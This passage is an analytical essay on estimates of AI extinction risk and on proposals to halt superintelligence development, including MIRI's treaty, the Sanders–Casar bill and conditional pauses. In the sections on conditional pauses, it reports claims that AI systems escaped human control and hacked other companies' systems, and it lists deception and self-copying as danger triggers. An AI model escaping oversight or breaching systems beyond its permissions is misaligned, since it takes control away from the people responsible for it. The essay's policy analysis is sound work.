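Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, calls the claim "wildly irresponsible". He argues that during the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists could study earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Yet the public hears "10%" from a senior scientist and assumes it is an expert measurement. Gold wants AI researchers to explain how things could go wrong without attaching a probability.

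He is right about how people hear such numbers, but leaving them out has a drawback too. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the near future. "Meaningful" could be 1% or 40%, and someone who would accept a risk of at most 2% needs to know which.

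Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, calls estimating annihilation "useless". In the same paragraph he puts the chance of complete extinction so low that "it isn't worth discussing". This is also an estimate, though not a numerical one, and it supports a policy just as Hubinger's does. Lambert thinks human bottlenecks will prevent explosive progress when AI works on improving AI. A commenter replies that OpenAI's agents have already hacked another company without such progress, and suspects that he and Lambert really disagree about how capable AI will become.

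Axios suggests that inside an AI company, 10% can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty". Someone who uses the figure this way means that extinction is a serious possibility and that they can't be more exact. That is worth knowing, but it isn't evidence that the risk is 10% rather than 3% or 30%.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The most basic reason the probability of extinction is hard to estimate is the lack of past cases. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain that the methods engineers use to assess risk in reactors don't suit general-purpose AI, because people use it in a very wide range of settings and it can fail in ways that nobody has listed. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, they report that the field has no agreed best method. Researchers have written detailed scenarios of AI catastrophe but have few ways of assigning probabilities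 to them.

Extinction is especially hard to estimate because it would take several steps. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that even an unprecedented global disaster might leave survivors, since people live in many places and conditions. An AI system would first have to cause serious harm. The harm would then have to spread, people would have to fail to stop it, and the survivors would have to fail to recover. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the rest, and they decline to give a probability for the whole chain. People who do give one have to guess at several steps, and moderate disagreements about each step multiply into a large disagreement about the total, as they did in the calculations of Cappelen and colleagues.

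With so little evidence about AI risk, people seldom have to change their minds about it. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, contrasts this with relativity in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). Physicists once found it absurd that moving clocks run slow, but experiments soon settled the matter. He thinks people tend to keep their first intuition about AI risk unless their friends think differently. He doesn't blame them, because he finds the arguments on both sides weak.

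Estimates of the risk vary partly because they use different definitions and time spans. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 20% from Yoshua Bengio, 50% from the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky and more than 80% from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, but warns that such figures are hard to compare.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the 2023 survey's question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. People who attend a talk on AI and extinction are not a representative sample of any wider group. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have led people to imagine AI development without restrictions.

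### Nielsen's objection

Estimates also depend on what people will do, so Nielsen rejects the idea of a "probability of doom". He calls it "badly misleading" because humanity can make some choices that lead almost inevitably to disaster and others that make it extremely unlikely. He became frustrated with hearing people at AI companies use the term as if their own decisions had no effect on the outcome. He still thinks the risk is large enough to take very seriously.

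The usual reply is to give a separate probability for each choice. A doctor can tell a smoker the chance of lung cancer if they quit and the chance if they don't. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly asked experts about slow and rapid progress, and their answers differed by a factor of five. A decision about a halt requires the probability of extinction with a halt and the probability without one, but a single P(doom) mixes the two.

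This answers Nielsen's objection to the concept, but not his complaint about the companies. A voter can reasonably treat what Anthropic does next as a fact to predict, but Hubinger helps to decide it. When the head of a safety team says 10%, he is partly forecasting his own behaviour, which an outsider is not, so he should also say what would bring the number down. Hubinger at least named what is missing, a plan for aligning superintelligence.

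### Too unreliable for policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further than Gold in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They consider three ways of arriving at a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but AI has caused no extinctions to count. The second is to calculate from well-tested theory, as astronomers do with an asteroid's path, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement. They argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of personal judgement, because it owes those people a justification that others can examine.

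They also doubt that a good forecasting record helps. One forecaster may give 1% to events that really have a 1% chance, while another gives them 0.1%. Nearly every time, the event doesn't happen and both look right, so it would take hundreds of similar questions to find out which is better. For someone who would accept at most a 0.5% chance of extinction, the difference between 1% and 0.1% decides whether to halt.

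One reply is that the alternative to a halt also rests on a guess. A government that lets companies build superintelligence is acting as if the risk were acceptably low, and it has no better evidence for this than its critics have for the opposite. Grace and colleagues make a similar point in defence of their survey, writing that unreliable "educated guesses are what we must all rely on". Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Neither a halt nor unrestricted development meets that standard, because a halt would be a serious mistake if the risk were one in a billion, and unrestricted development would be a far worse one if the risk were 50%.

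Unreliable probability estimates weaken the case of whichever side bears the burden of proof, and Häggström and Russell would place that burden on developers. Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case that nobody can meet it, but they need a separate argument about who should bear it.

People can also act without settling on a number. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026), a Fields medalist, says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position. He still joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety, because the stakes are so high and he doesn't know how worried to be. He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives on average. He has to believe that the risk is at least 0.1%, but he doesn't have to decide whether it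 is 1% or 30%. This reasoning works for research, which costs little. A halt would cost much more, so its advocates have to say more about how large the risk is.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Even a careful argument that a system is safe can contain a mistake. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about the risk from particle colliders, the philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg explain why this matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. The chance of a mistake may then be much larger than the calculated risk, so the true risk depends mostly on what happens if the argument is wrong.

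Suppose a calculation gives a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction. There is a one-in-1,000 chance that the reasoning is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 1%. The overall risk is

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Improving the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would make no noticeable difference. Only a better check on the reasoning would.

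One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance of a serious mistake. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion.

The same calculation applies to estimates that are already high. In the table below, the 2.6% is Bentham's Bulldog's figure for misaligned AI, the 99% is roughly Yudkowsky's, and the chances of a flaw are only illustrations.

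| Estimated risk | Chance that the reasoning is flawed | Risk if it is | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | One in 1,000 | 1% | One in 100,000 |
| One in a billion | 10% | 1% | One in 1,000 |
| 2.6% | 30% | 20% | 7.8% |
| 99% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 99% | 75% | 10% | 32% |

Doubt about the reasoning moves both very high and very low probabilities towards the middle, but it changes the low ones far more. A small chance of a flaw multiplies a one-in-a-billion risk by thousands, while even a 75% chance of a flaw only reduces a 99% risk to about a third.

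Someone could misuse this argument to make anything look dangerous. A toaster's safety certificate may contain an error, but the chance of extinction would still be practically zero, because people have used toasters for a century without harm to the species. Similarly, cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon for billions of years with more energy than colliders produce, and both are still here, so physicists don't have to rely on one theory about black holes to show that colliders are safe. If two safety arguments share no assumptions and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Superintelligence has no natural precedent to provide a second, independent argument, and two safety tests that both depend on an AI behaving honestly would share their weakest assumption.

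### How much each argument depends on the numbers

The high-probability argument depends on high estimates, and surveys and tournaments give it little support. The typical AI researcher in 2023 said 5%, and the typical specialist in the 2022 tournament said 3%. Its advocates therefore have to rely on the reasons Yudkowsky and Soares give, which readers must judge for themselves. The argument still holds up under a good deal of doubt. With a ceiling of 33%, it fails in the table only when the chance of a flaw reaches about three in four.

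The low-ceiling argument needs only that nobody can get the estimate of the risk below the ceiling. If the ceiling is Aaronson's 2%, the unreliability of the estimates is a serious problem, because the specialists' median of 3% supports a halt and the superforecasters' 0.38% does not. If the ceiling is Russell's one in 100 million a year, the unreliability hardly matters. Even the superforecasters' figure, spread evenly up to 2100, is nearly 5,000 times that ceiling. Someone who was 99% sure that AI poses no danger, and gave the specialists' 3% only a 1% chance of being right, would still arrive at an annual risk almost 400 times Russell's ceiling.

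Disagreement among experts therefore strengthens the case for a halt for anyone who sets a strict ceiling on the risk, because their estimate can fall below that ceiling only if they are nearly certain that the worried experts are wrong. A critic can object that a few experts worry about almost every new technology. But physicists could answer the worry about the collider with evidence from nature. Developers would need comparably strong evidence to answer the worry about superintelligence, and nobody has it yet.

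The strict zero-tolerance argument requires only that extinction is possible, so criticism of P(doom) can't weaken it. Nobody in these disputes has shown that extinction is impossible, and even Lambert's probability, "so low it isn't worth discussing", is above zero.

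## What a halt would achieve and when it could end

Every argument for a halt needs the premise that stopping would lower the risk, because even a 90% chance of extinction is no reason for a halt that would leave the chance at 90%. Few advocates spell this premise out. In *AI pause can be the best course of action*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lukas Gloor (2024) complains that people argue too much about how high the risk is and too little about whether a pause would reduce it. He puts the risk at 70%, but argues that a five-year pause would be worth having even if the risk were only 5% and the pause cut it to 4%.

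One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The size of the reduction matters as much as the starting level, so a halt that cuts the risk from 5% to 1% does more good than one that cuts it from 90% to 88%.

Gloor accepts that some people would die preventable deaths during a pause but thinks the pause would still be better on balance. Whether it would be depends on whose lives count. About 310 million people die in five years. If a successful superintelligence would have saved nearly all of them, a five-year pause would have to cut the risk of extinction by almost four percentage points to save as many living people as would die because of the delay. A cut of one point would be enough if superintelligence would have saved far fewer people, or if the loss of all later generations counts for a great deal.

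Gloor also asks critics to judge the best pause that advocates could realistically get, rather than one that ignores side effects. That is fair, but governments often pass something worse, and an estimate of what a halt would achieve has to account for that.

### How a halt could backfire

A common objection to a halt is that careful developers would stop while careless ones caught up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

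Suppose a careful company would run a 10% risk of extinction and a careless rival a 30% risk. A halt that binds only the careful company then triples the risk. This objection to a partial halt has much less force against Yudkowsky and Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone whoever built it. Their reason for needing a global halt is that a national one would gain only a few months.

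Scher and colleagues reply that the halt must cover every country. They expect the United States and China to lead a coalition, attract other countries by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose sanctions on those that refuse. They admit that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to this. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Advocates of a national halt can't claim that it would bring the safety that only a global halt would.

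A halt might also lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. If companies keep buying chips and researchers keep improving algorithms during the halt, developers could then train a far more capable system without first building the intermediate models from which they might have learned something about safety. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of computing operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 243 in five years. By that point, developers could stay within a limit of 10^24 operations and train an AI that would have needed about 2.4 × 10^26 when the halt began.

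This is the main reason they want to restrict research as well as training, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". Restricting research addresses the algorithms but not the chips, because their treaty lets existing chips stay in use and factories make new ones. They admit that a country could use those chips to break out of the treaty quickly, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take a decade or more. Ending the halt gradually, instead of letting every company start again on the same day, would reduce the danger of a jump. One of their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions is a single, internationally monitored project that proceeds cautiously.

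Enforcement could cause a war. Treaty members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, but could then disrupt a project that ignored them. Scher and colleagues think one superintelligence built outside the treaty would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, and a nuclear-armed government might retaliate if others attacked its data centres. They include a process for settling disputes to keep such attacks rare. They also point out that the race to build more powerful AI may itself tempt countries to strike first.

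How much the risk of war counts against a halt depends on the argument for halting. An 8% chance of a war that killed a billion people would cause as many expected deaths as a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk would prevent. Someone who counts only deaths would therefore see no gain from that trade, while someone who puts avoiding extinction before every other goal would accept it, because a war that killed a billion people would still leave survivors.

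A halt would also give up whatever protection superintelligence might offer against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other threats. Advocates can answer that specialised AI could provide some of that protection, and the treaty exempts safe, narrow uses such as self-driving cars. A halt would stop new models from making biological weapons easier to build. But some risk from these threats would remain, and it would add up for as long as the halt lasted.

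### When waiting stops being worthwhile

A simple calculation shows how long a halt should last if only the survival of humanity counts. It assumes that people can choose when to launch a superintelligence, and that a successful launch would end every other threat of extinction. Let p be the chance that the launch kills everyone, r the yearly rate at which safety research reduces that chance, and h the yearly risk of extinction from other causes.

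Another year of waiting lowers the danger from AI by about r × p. It also exposes humanity to the background risk h, but this matters only in the cases where the launch would have succeeded, which have probability 1 − p. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

r × p > h × (1 − p),

which is the same as p > h/(h + r). The calculation has the same form as Bostrom's timing model, with the extinction of humanity in place of each person's own death.

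If the background risk is 0.1% a year and research reduces the danger, p, at a rate of 10% a year, people should launch when p reaches 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. Reaching that level takes about 23 years if p starts at 10%, and about 45 years if it starts at 90%. The table gives the total chance of extinction, from AI or anything else, for halts of different lengths.

| Length of the halt | Background risk during it | Total risk if AI starts at 10% | Total risk if AI starts at 90% |
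|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| 5 years | 0.5% | 6.5% | 55% |
| 23 years | 2.3% | 3.3% | 11% |
| 45 years | 4.4% | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| 161 years | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Someone who thinks extinction is 10% likely and someone who thinks it is 90% likely should both want a halt, and should agree to end it when the risk has fallen to about 1%. Their disagreement about how likely extinction is affects only how long they expect the halt to last, and those estimates differ by only a factor of two.

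With a ceiling of zero, the halt never ends, because a danger that shrinks by a percentage each year never reaches zero. With a ceiling of one in 100 million, a danger that starts at 10% takes 161 years to fall far enough, and by then the background risk has added up to 15%. On these numbers, waiting that long is more likely to end in extinction than launching immediately at 10%. Anyone who wants so strict a limit has to expect faster progress on safety or a much lower background risk.

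The inputs are only illustrations. The background figure is probably too high, since the Metaculus forecast of about two percentage points by 2100 is less than 0.03% a year. With the lower figure, people should wait until the danger falls to about 0.3%, which takes 36 years if it starts at 10% and 58 years if it starts at 90%. Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the danger, and the rate may not be steady.

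The rate at which safety research reduces the danger matters most. If the danger falls by only 1% a year, then under the formula people should launch once it reaches about 9%. Starting from 10%, they would wait less than ten years and gain almost nothing. Starting from 90%, they would wait about 230 years. If safety work stalls completely, waiting only adds background risk, so under the formula they should launch immediately, even at 90%.

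That last result is hard to accept. It follows because the calculation gives no value to the time before the launch. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would last about another thousand years on average, and most people would not risk those centuries for a 10% chance of something better. The calculation also assumes that the stall is permanent. If research has a fair chance of progressing again, waiting can still be right.

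A halt could stall safety research if researchers had no advanced models to study. It could also speed that research up if companies moved talented people from building stronger AI to making it safe. An advocate of a halt needs some reason to expect the second effect to outweigh the first.

A government that sees a 1% chance each year of its own destruction might use that figure for h, and would then launch once the danger fell to about 9%, instead of waiting for 1%. Progress on safety could therefore make things worse. If researchers found a method that cut the danger from 15% to 8%, such a government, which had been waiting, would go ahead, even though humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the danger fell much further.

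### Real end conditions

Proposals for a halt do not specify a probability of extinction at which it should end. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty would require progress on safety before the halt ends, and the *Statement on Superintelligence* would require scientific consensus and public support. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. A conditional pause lets development continue until tests reveal a specified danger.

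| Proposal | What it stops | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty | Training above 10^24 operations and research that leads towards superintelligence | A record of solving alignment problems, consensus that the methods work, controls on misuse and a monitored international project |
| Pause in the Sanders and Casar bill | Work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | A fully staffed federal department with clear rules |
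| Ban in the same bill | Superintelligence and any system with a "precursor" trait | Nothing, short of a new law |
| Conditional pause | Further development, once a model shows a specified danger | Evidence that the developer can control that danger |

### The treaty

The treaty would cap training runs at 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the cap to train. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

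Checking for forbidden research is harder because it may leave no physical trace. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check approved training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest secret research.

The halt would last until AI development is no longer "catastrophically dangerous". Scher and colleagues suggest that this might require a field of alignment research with years of success behind it, and they would let world leaders add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Success and consensus can justify a low estimate of the danger, but not an estimate of zero. The treaty therefore suits people who think extinction is likely and people who would accept a small risk of it, but not people who would accept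 none.

Someone who accepts everything Yudkowsky and Soares say would find the track record less reassuring, because it would come from systems too weak to kill everyone. That person would want an explanation of why the methods should still work on a superintelligence, and the consensus requirement would provide one only if the experts insisted on it.

Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. They also recognise that the treaty may start to fail before the conditions for ending it are met. Leaders might then have to choose between the danger of someone else's secret project and the danger of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. In the timing calculation, secret projects count as extra background risk. If they added a 1% chance of extinction each year, the best time for a monitored launch would be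 when its danger had fallen to about 10%, instead of 1%. The decision to end the halt should therefore depend on both how well the treaty is holding and how safe the technology has become.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

The bill's pause would start immediately. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company wanting to build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

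This end condition depends on the regulator's readiness, so a department could meet it by hiring its staff and publishing its rules while extinction was still 50% likely. The pause gives officials time to prepare, which is useful on any view, but whether it satisfies someone who would accept only a low risk of extinction depends on how much safety the rules demand. If the department required the kind of proof that Russell wants, ending the pause would change little in practice.

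The permanent ban makes no exception for a superintelligence that turns out to be safe. This fits the views of people who accept no chance of extinction, however small, and of people who think a world with superintelligence would be worse even if everyone survived. Someone who thinks extinction is likely with current methods has no reason to ban better ones, unless they believe no method could ever make superintelligence safe.

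The sponsors' reasons point to a conditional ban. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Sanders speaks of systems "that humanity cannot fully control" and Casar of AI "too powerful to control". Both leave room for a superintelligence that people could control. Supporters of the bill give different reasons. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer, who thinks existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of the present course. He calls a ban a good thing "for the foreseeable future", not necessarily forever. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says only that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

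The ban may also cover more than its name suggests. In their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar include systems that merely "match" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six "precursor" traits, any one of which would make a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and others include deceiving people and helping to design weapons. The sponsors have said that today's models can already automate research and hack into computers, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw existing frontier AI.

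If Reason is right, the models stopped by the pause would remain illegal after it ended, because the permanent ban would still apply to them. A developer might be able to make a model legal by removing its forbidden abilities, since the summary also gives the new agency the job of supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities. That may be possible for hacking, but it is hard to see how a model could lose the ability to speed up AI research and remain an excellent programmer.

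The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would begin whether or not they are reached. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt in the United States alone would gain about six months, so its effect on the risk of extinction depends almost entirely on whether other countries follow. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, raises this as part of his objection in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He is open to a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, until people understand regulation and alignment much better, but he opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral.

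Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Reason reports that he thinks it might win some Republican support. He presents it as a measure to last until people have better control of the technology, so it is closer to a conditional halt than the original bill.

### Conditional pauses

AI companies have themselves promised to pause under certain conditions. Sanders's office quotes Meta as saying it would "stop development" and OpenAI as saying it would "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous for their safeguards. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. A government could turn such promises into law, for example by requiring a company to stop when a model can copy itself to other computers and keep running there without help.

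Pausing later would give safety researchers stronger models to study, which might speed up their work and shorten the pause. More people would probably support it, since a ban on building models that fail a particular test is easier to accept than a general ban. Companies would also give up less in the meantime.

Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a trigger might come too late. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who might train another. More chips will also have spread around the world by then, some perhaps into secret government facilities. Negotiation takes time too. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear treaty in 1991.

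A conditional pause suits someone who accepts a risk of about one percent and trusts the tests to give enough warning. It can't meet Russell's limit on acceptable risk, which is too low for any such test to verify. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone could still support a conditional pause, but only if the pause is certain to begin before the point of no return.

The promises also depend on who decides whether the condition has been met. Sanders's office says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems, and that none has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. The companies could reply that these incidents fell short of the danger they had in mind. A company judging its own case will always be tempted to say this, which is a good reason to have someone else decide.

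### When a new model does no harm

In June 2024 a commenter on Gloor's post imagined a huge campaign to stop GPT-5 because it might cause extinction. The campaign fails, GPT-5 comes out and nothing terrible happens, and the same thing happens with GPT-6 and GPT-7. By the time a dangerous model arrives, pausing AI has become "a laughing stock". The commenter would not support a pause until there was a significant chance of imminent danger, even if the overall risk were 5%.

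OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and models in the GPT-6 series, and humanity has survived. The idea of pausing AI has not become a laughing stock, since a senator has now introduced a bill to do it. But this doesn't fairly test the commenter's prediction, because the hacking incidents gave people new reasons to worry.

How much a harmless release should reassure people depends on what they expected. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that each new generation of AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone or a 0.1% chance. After five harmless generations, their confidence in the 10% figure should fall from 50% to 37%, and after 20 it should be 11%. Anyone who had predicted that GPT-5 would probably kill everyone should have changed their mind as soon as its release proved harmless.

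Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about superintelligence, so a harmless but less capable model does not refute them. But if, as models became more capable, they kept acting on the goals their developers intended, even in unfamiliar situations, the premise that training leaves an AI's goals unsettled would become less plausible. If Yudkowsky and Soares counted misbehaviour as evidence for their view and good behaviour as irrelevant, nothing short of superintelligence could count against it.

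A harmless release does little to weaken the low-ceiling argument, because someone who puts the risk of a release at 1% already expects it to be harmless 99 times out of 100. To be 95% confident from the record alone that the risk per release is below 2%, people would need about 150 harmless releases, and even then the next model might be unlike the earlier ones. Better understanding of how the models work, or evidence that safety methods keep working as abilities grow, should reduce the worry more.

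A harmless release is no evidence against the strict zero-tolerance argument, which doesn't depend on disaster being likely. But people who hold this view have to oppose every release that carries any risk, so they will repeatedly seem wrong to the public. Someone who would accept a very small risk can limit this damage to their credibility by saying in advance which abilities or incidents would justify a halt, and by not opposing models that don't meet those criteria.
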